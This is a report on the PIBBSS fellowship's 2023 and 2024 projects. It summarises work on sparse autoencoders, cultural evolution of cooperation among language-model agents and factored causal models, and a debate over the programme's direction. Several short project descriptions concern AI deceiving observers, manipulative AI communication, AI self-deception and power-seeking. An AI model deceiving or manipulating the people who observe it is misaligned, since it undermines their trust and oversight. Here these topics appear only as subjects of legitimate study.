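- Aysja Johnson argued that agents will favour "natural" abstractions because they cost less energy to use, and explored what a science of agency and life would need to explain.
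- Brady Pelkey connected research on the incentives of AI systems with causal models of systems that change over time.
- Giles Howdle and George Deane examined systems that come to see themselves as having intentions, and whether this could help them plan and lead them to seek power.
- Urte Laukaityte studied how memory might determine how far ahead an artificial system can look.

Others experimented with groups of language models. Matthew Lutz, who had studied army ants, looked for abilities that emerge in a collective of models but not in a single, stronger one. Modak repeatedly fed text through versions of GPT-3 to see how the text's traits evolved, and studied how models interact when they compete for space and resources. Hoelscher-Obermaier tested whether models could recognise their own writing and criticised MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark meant to measure ethical behaviour.

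Eleni Angelou ran experiments on how easily prompts could steer individual models, then compared two ways of studying models, one like behavioural psychology and the other like neuroscience. Nischal Mainali worked on interpretability, studying language models with geometric methods that neuroscientists use on populations of brain cells. One fellow, whom the organisers did not name, warned that methods from computational neuroscience do not transfer one-to-one to interpretability and that some may be of no use there.

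Sammy Martin surveyed how people might misuse very advanced AI, with particular attention to war, and outlined six strategies for governing its development. Tom Ringstrom mathematically modeled how an observer infers an agent's intentions from its movements and how the agent could exploit this to deceive the observer. Cooper planned to distinguish manipulative from good-faith communication by AI systems and to ask when a user would be justified in trusting such a system. Deane's second project was on whether AI systems could deceive themselves through a mechanism like the one behind some human delusions.

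### Subjects and careers

Nora and Dusan observed that most of the projects drew on natural systems and relatively few on social ones. They still believed that social systems offered valuable lessons, and attributed the imbalance to recruitment. Weil and Oldenburg, whose projects drew on social systems, both published papers, so the imbalance was probably not caused by a lack of good questions.

The organisers also said they were surprised by the 2023 fellows' lasting commitment to AI risk. They believed the programme had moved more people into the field than in 2022. Some fellows had since published relevant research or taught university courses on AI safety. Others had joined the Astra fellowship or organisations such as Apart and the Transformative Futures Institute, or had become PIBBSS affiliates. One mentor gave a fellow a 20% chance of clearly surpassing everyone else in alignment.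 The organisers gave no names or numbers for the career moves, so outsiders cannot compare the two years or tell who would have entered the field anyway.

Weil told AXRP that he had known about AI risk for more than a decade but had considered it a technical problem, with no obvious role for him. He began to reconsider a year or two before the fellowship. His mentor, Alan Chan, then brought him up to speed on the technical side, and he learned from the other fellows in Prague. The fellowship seems to have turned an existing interest into a profession. By February 2026, Weil was an associate professor, a senior fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, and a board member of Principles of Intelligence, the organisation that runs the fellowship.

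## What did the 2024 fellows present, and had the programme moved towards mainstream machine learning?

The second symposium ran online on the evenings of 10 to 13 September 2024, in much the same format as the first. PIBBSS (2024) scheduled 13 talks. All 12 fellows spoke, as did Nischal Mainali from the 2023 cohort, who presented solvable mathematical models of in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. PIBBSS later linked to recordings of every 2024 fellow's talk except the journalist's.

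### Features that fire together

Matthew Clarke studied sparse autoencoders, which were then among the most popular tools in interpretability. A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, probably because the model represents more concepts than it has neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that translates the activity in one layer of the model into a new set of units, called latents, and then rebuilds an approximation of the original activity from them. Training penalises both errors in the rebuilding and total activity among the latents, so only a few are active at once. Many latents respond to something a person can name, such as a day of the week.

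Researchers hope to label the latents one by one and then use the labels to tell what a model is processing. This works only if the meaning of one latent doesn't depend on which others are active. Clarke and his mentor, Joseph Bloom, tested this with Hardik Bhatnagar by counting how often pairs of latents were active on the same token (a word or fragment of a word). If two independent latents are each active on 1% of tokens, they should both be active on one token in 10,000, or about 200 times in a sample of two million.

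Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom published the results in December 2024 as *Compositionality and Ambiguity*. They used GPT2-Small, a 2019 model from OpenAI, and Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model from 2024. In both models, many pairs coincided much more rarely than independence would imply, and some much more often. PIBBSS called this pattern heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are unusually common.

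The team then looked for clusters by scoring each pair of latents: the number of tokens on which both were active, divided by the number on which at least one was. This stops a latent that is active almost everywhere from seeming related to everything. After they dropped the low-scoring pairs, small groups of latents remained, many of which made sense.

In one GPT2-Small cluster of eight latents, seven stood for the days of the week. The eighth was active alongside any of the seven when the day's name had no space in front of it, but a researcher labelling latents one at a time would have mistaken it for a second latent for Tuesday. In Gemma-2-2b, the balance between a latent for "some of" and one for "all of" shifted across phrases for the quantities in between, from "many of" to "almost all of". Other clusters seemed to reflect ambiguity. The word "how" activated one latent in a clear question,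 another in "how difficult this issue is", and both in a phrase that could be read either way.

However, the clusters became smaller and rarer as the autoencoders grew from 768 latents to 49,152, so researchers can partly avoid the problem by training larger ones. Most latents in the clusters also still made sense individually. The team chose its examples by hand, and some clusters were puzzling, such as one that covered the number words from "two" to "ten" but not "one". Clarke later commented that autoencoders probably recover such combinations in only a few cases, and that looking for them this way did not seem scalable.

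Researchers were still working on the question in 2026. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) argues that latents which jointly represent one concept can be found only from how they fire together, but warns that raw counts of joint firing also pick up separate concepts that tend to appear in the same texts. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) offers preliminary evidence that the whole set of active latents is a meaningful unit. But when its experiments changed the meaning of a text in controlled ways, the changes in the set did not match the changes people would see in the meaning. Reading latents in groups may therefore be necessary but unreliable.

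Before the fellowship, Clarke was a postdoctoral researcher at University College London's Cancer Institute, where he worked on predicting how tumours evolve and resist treatment. He has since moved into interpretability.

### Does cooperation evolve among language models?

Aron Vallinder asked whether a population of AI agents would learn to cooperate over many generations. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) uses the Donor Game, which economists and biologists use to study reputation. Twelve agents start with 10 units each. In each of 12 rounds they form pairs, and one agent in each pair may give some of its units to the other, who receives double the amount. The roles alternate. No two agents meet twice, so a recipient cannot return a gift directly, and giving benefits the donor only if other agents reward it. Each donor therefore sees what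 the recipient gave in the previous round, what that recipient's partner had given before that, and so on for up to three rounds.

The average stays at 10 units if everyone keeps everything and reaches 30,720 if everyone always gives everything. After each game the richer half of the agents survive, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. This continues for ten generations. Vallinder and Hughes compared three models released in the first half of 2024, running each five times in populations made up only of that model.

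| Model | Result over ten generations | Encounters with punishment, when available | Effect of allowing punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Cooperation grew in three runs of five | 0.06% | Higher average resources |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Mixed, with several promising runs that collapsed | 14.29% | Much lower average resources |
| GPT-4o | Slight decline in all five runs | 1.65% | Little change |

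In a second version of the game, agents could punish a recipient by spending some units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. The Gemini agents punished so often that they impoverished one another. The Claude agents did better with the option but almost never used it. The threat of punishment may have been enough to improve their results, but the results varied too much across the five runs to be sure.

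The paper describes Claude's cooperation as reliable, but it failed in two of the five runs. In the three successful runs, the first generation gave away between 50% and 54% on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suspected that a population whose initial giving falls below some threshold will end up mutually selfish. When donors could see only one round back instead of three, Claude's gains shrank and Gemini's disappeared.

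It is less clear that evolution caused the gains. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. If a model tends to revise any strategy in one direction, donations will drift that way even without selection. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledged that they could not rule this out without testing new agents against a fixed population. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) took up the problem by adding a neutral condition without selection, in a market whose rules the agents did not know. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) pursued another of Vallinder and Hughes's suggestions and analysed when public gossip lets self-interested agents build this kind of cooperation.

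The AAMAS conference, which had published Ninell Oldenburg's work from the 2023 fellowship, accepted Vallinder's paper as an extended abstract. The developers have long since replaced all three models, so the ranking is of historical interest. The method remains more useful, and it is cheap. A run cost about $10 with Claude and nine cents with Gemini.

### Causes at two levels of description

Magdalena Wache worked on the mathematics of causation. Researchers usually draw causal relationships as a graph, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. The graph also shows which variables stop being informative about each other once a third is known. In *Factored space models*, Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024) showed that graphs generally fail to capture this when one variable is just a summary of others.

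Their standard example is a gas, whose temperature depends entirely on the energies of its particles. Suppose a thermometer measures the temperature with a small random error. Someone who knows the temperature can learn nothing more about the reading by examining the particles, and someone who knows every particle's energy can learn nothing more about it from the temperature, which they can already calculate. Both statements are true, but under the rules of causal graphs they imply that the reading is unrelated to either the particles or the temperature, so no graph can represent the situation correctly.

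A factored space model starts from independent sources of randomness, here the particles' energies and the thermometer's error. Every variable, at any level of description, has a history, roughly the smallest set of sources that determines it. Two variables are structurally independent if their histories share no source. The model gets both statements right. With the temperature fixed, the reading varies only with the thermometer's error and the energies vary only with the particles, so their histories don't overlap. With all the energies fixed, the temperature cannot vary, so its history is empty and overlaps with no other.

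The main theorem connects this to ordinary statistics. Two variables are structurally independent given a third exactly when they are statistically independent given that third under every possible assignment of probabilities to the sources. Requiring every assignment excludes independence that holds only for particular probabilities. If two coins are fair, knowing how the first lands doesn't help predict whether they match. But if the second lands heads 51% of the time, a head on the first makes a match slightly more likely. The first coin's result and whether the coins match have overlapping histories, so they are not structurally independent in either case.

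Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which specialised in agent foundations, had conceived the framework and first proved the theorem in 2021. Wache clarified how the framework relates to causal graphs, developed examples, formalised proofs and wrote most of the paper. PIBBSS praised her for making difficult ideas accessible. The paper leaves applications to future work but suggests interpretability as one. A network's individual computations and its apparent goals also describe one system at different levels.

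### The other projects

Agustín Martinez Suñé combined language models with automated planning, in which software uses a formal description of what each action does to search for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. He aimed to give agents built on language models measurable safety guarantees, though these can be only as reliable as the formal description. PIBBSS reported that the fellowship led directly to an informal offer of postdoctoral work at a leading university, and that he had begun to set up an AI safety scholarship programme for Argentina.

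Yevgeny Liokumovich, an assistant professor of mathematics in Toronto, contributed to singular learning theory, which Guillaume Corlouer had tested the year before. The theory's usual formula for comparing solutions keeps only the terms that grow with the amount of data. Liokumovich worked out further terms, including the constant one, which can matter when data are limited. He also extended the Jeffreys prior, a standard choice of starting probabilities in Bayesian statistics, to the singular models the theory covers. He planned to keep working with interpretability researchers and perhaps supervise doctoral students in AI safety.

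Euan McLean looked for ways to test whether language models are conscious, in the sense of having subjective experience. He proposed introspection experiments to distinguish a model's direct access to its own states from knowledge it gains indirectly. His mentor said the work had produced valuable new ideas, but PIBBSS listed no career change for him.

Baram Sosis tried several ways to measure what a language model believes while it reasons step by step. Jan Bauer used ideas from computational neuroscience to study the geometry of in-context learning. Wesley Erickson examined how occasional very large random fluctuations affect training by stochastic gradient descent. Mateusz Bagiński analysed basic concepts of mind and agency. Nadine Spychala, the part-time fellow, made a preliminary study of whether mathematical measures of emergence could help evaluate AI systems. Shaun Raviv, the journalist,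 described what he had learned and how he planned to use it.

### The argument over direction

That same month, PIBBSS's supporters argued in public about where it was heading. Ryan Kidd explained his $25,000 donation in *Why I funded PIBBSS* (Kidd, 2024). He valued the organisation for backing speculative basic research that other institutions neglected. He thought some of this research was unlikely to pay off, but that it might be critical if alignment proved harder than he expected or if very capable AI arrived later. He feared that PIBBSS was turning towards mainstream interpretability, which might attract money but would leave the field without its best home for "weird ideas".

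Bloom, an interpretability researcher who had just mentored Clarke, disagreed. He wanted 10 to 20% of fellows to do empirical work, with about half of those in interpretability. He argued that PIBBSS admits people with unusual backgrounds who might not get into a programme like Kidd's MATS, and that interpretability is young enough to need them. At the retreat he had also seen theorists and experimenters help each other.

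Nora Ammann, who had stepped down as leader in June but remained on the board, supported a share of roughly 10 to 15% and would begin to worry about losing something essential if it rose above 20%. Any change was due to dissatisfaction with the research from the first two years. Ammann had seen many attractive theories lead nowhere because nobody had to turn the abstract ideas into predictions about a real system.

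Lucas Teixeira, the research director, went further, saying that PIBBSS had always studied existing systems as stand-ins for future AI, and that today's neural networks are probably closer stand-ins than brains or markets, though still imperfect. He preferred theory that researchers could quickly test on neural networks to the traditional sequence of philosophy, then mathematics, then engineering. But he did not want to limit the fellowship to work he preferred, especially after MIRI had changed course.

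Adam Scholl, another commenter, found it hard to imagine Darwin, Carnot or Shannon saying their work depended on immediate feedback from existing systems, and asked whether PIBBSS would have admitted them. Teixeira said it would. He expected that Carnot and Shannon had learned much from the industry of their day. He rejected the idea that researchers need long periods of philosophy before they can begin to experiment. By then the two sides agreed that theory needs evidence, but disagreed about how soon it needs it and where the evidence should come from.

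### Counting the projects

The fellows' projects provide a rough check on Kidd's worry. In the table, a fellow counts as an experimenter if at least one of their projects involved experiments on an already trained language model. The last row is broader and counts any fellow who studied language models or the training of neural networks, even if only through theory.

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
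| Fellows | 18 | 12 |
| Experimented on trained language models | 5 (28%) | 3 to 5 (25–42%) |
| Studied language models or neural network training | 6 (33%) | 8 (67%) |

The five experimenters in 2023 were Eleni Angelou, Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier, Matthew Lutz, Mainali and Sambita Modak. In 2024, Clarke, Vallinder and Sosis were clearly experimenters. PIBBSS described Martinez Suñé's and Bauer's projects too briefly to show whether they were too, and counting either one would raise the experimenters' share of the 12-person cohort by eight percentage points. These figures are not firm evidence of a turn towards experiments. In 2023 the share was already above Ammann's 20%, although Ammann may have used a narrower definition of empirical machine learning.

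The 2024 projects engaged more with present-day machine learning, as PIBBSS reported and the last row shows, but much of that work was far from mainstream. Vallinder took his method from the study of human culture, and McLean investigated consciousness. Only Clarke's project was plainly the kind of interpretability Kidd had in mind. That is one fellow in 12, within the range Bloom had recommended.

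Kidd's concern fits the affiliate programme better. Teixeira said that his preference for quick tests had shaped the first group of affiliates most strongly. In its funding request, PIBBSS highlighted a paper by Adam Shai and colleagues on how language models represent beliefs. The paper was also interpretability work, but Kidd named Shai's approach as one of the programme's successes, so he evidently objected more to conventional work than to interpretability itself.

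The 2024 cohort had also become narrower in that nobody gave a talk on law, although PIBBSS's invitation to the symposium had listed legal tools for reducing catastrophic risk among its sample topics. In its plans for 2025, PIBBSS promised a better balance between technical and theoretical work and called the diversity of its research directions the programme's usual strength.
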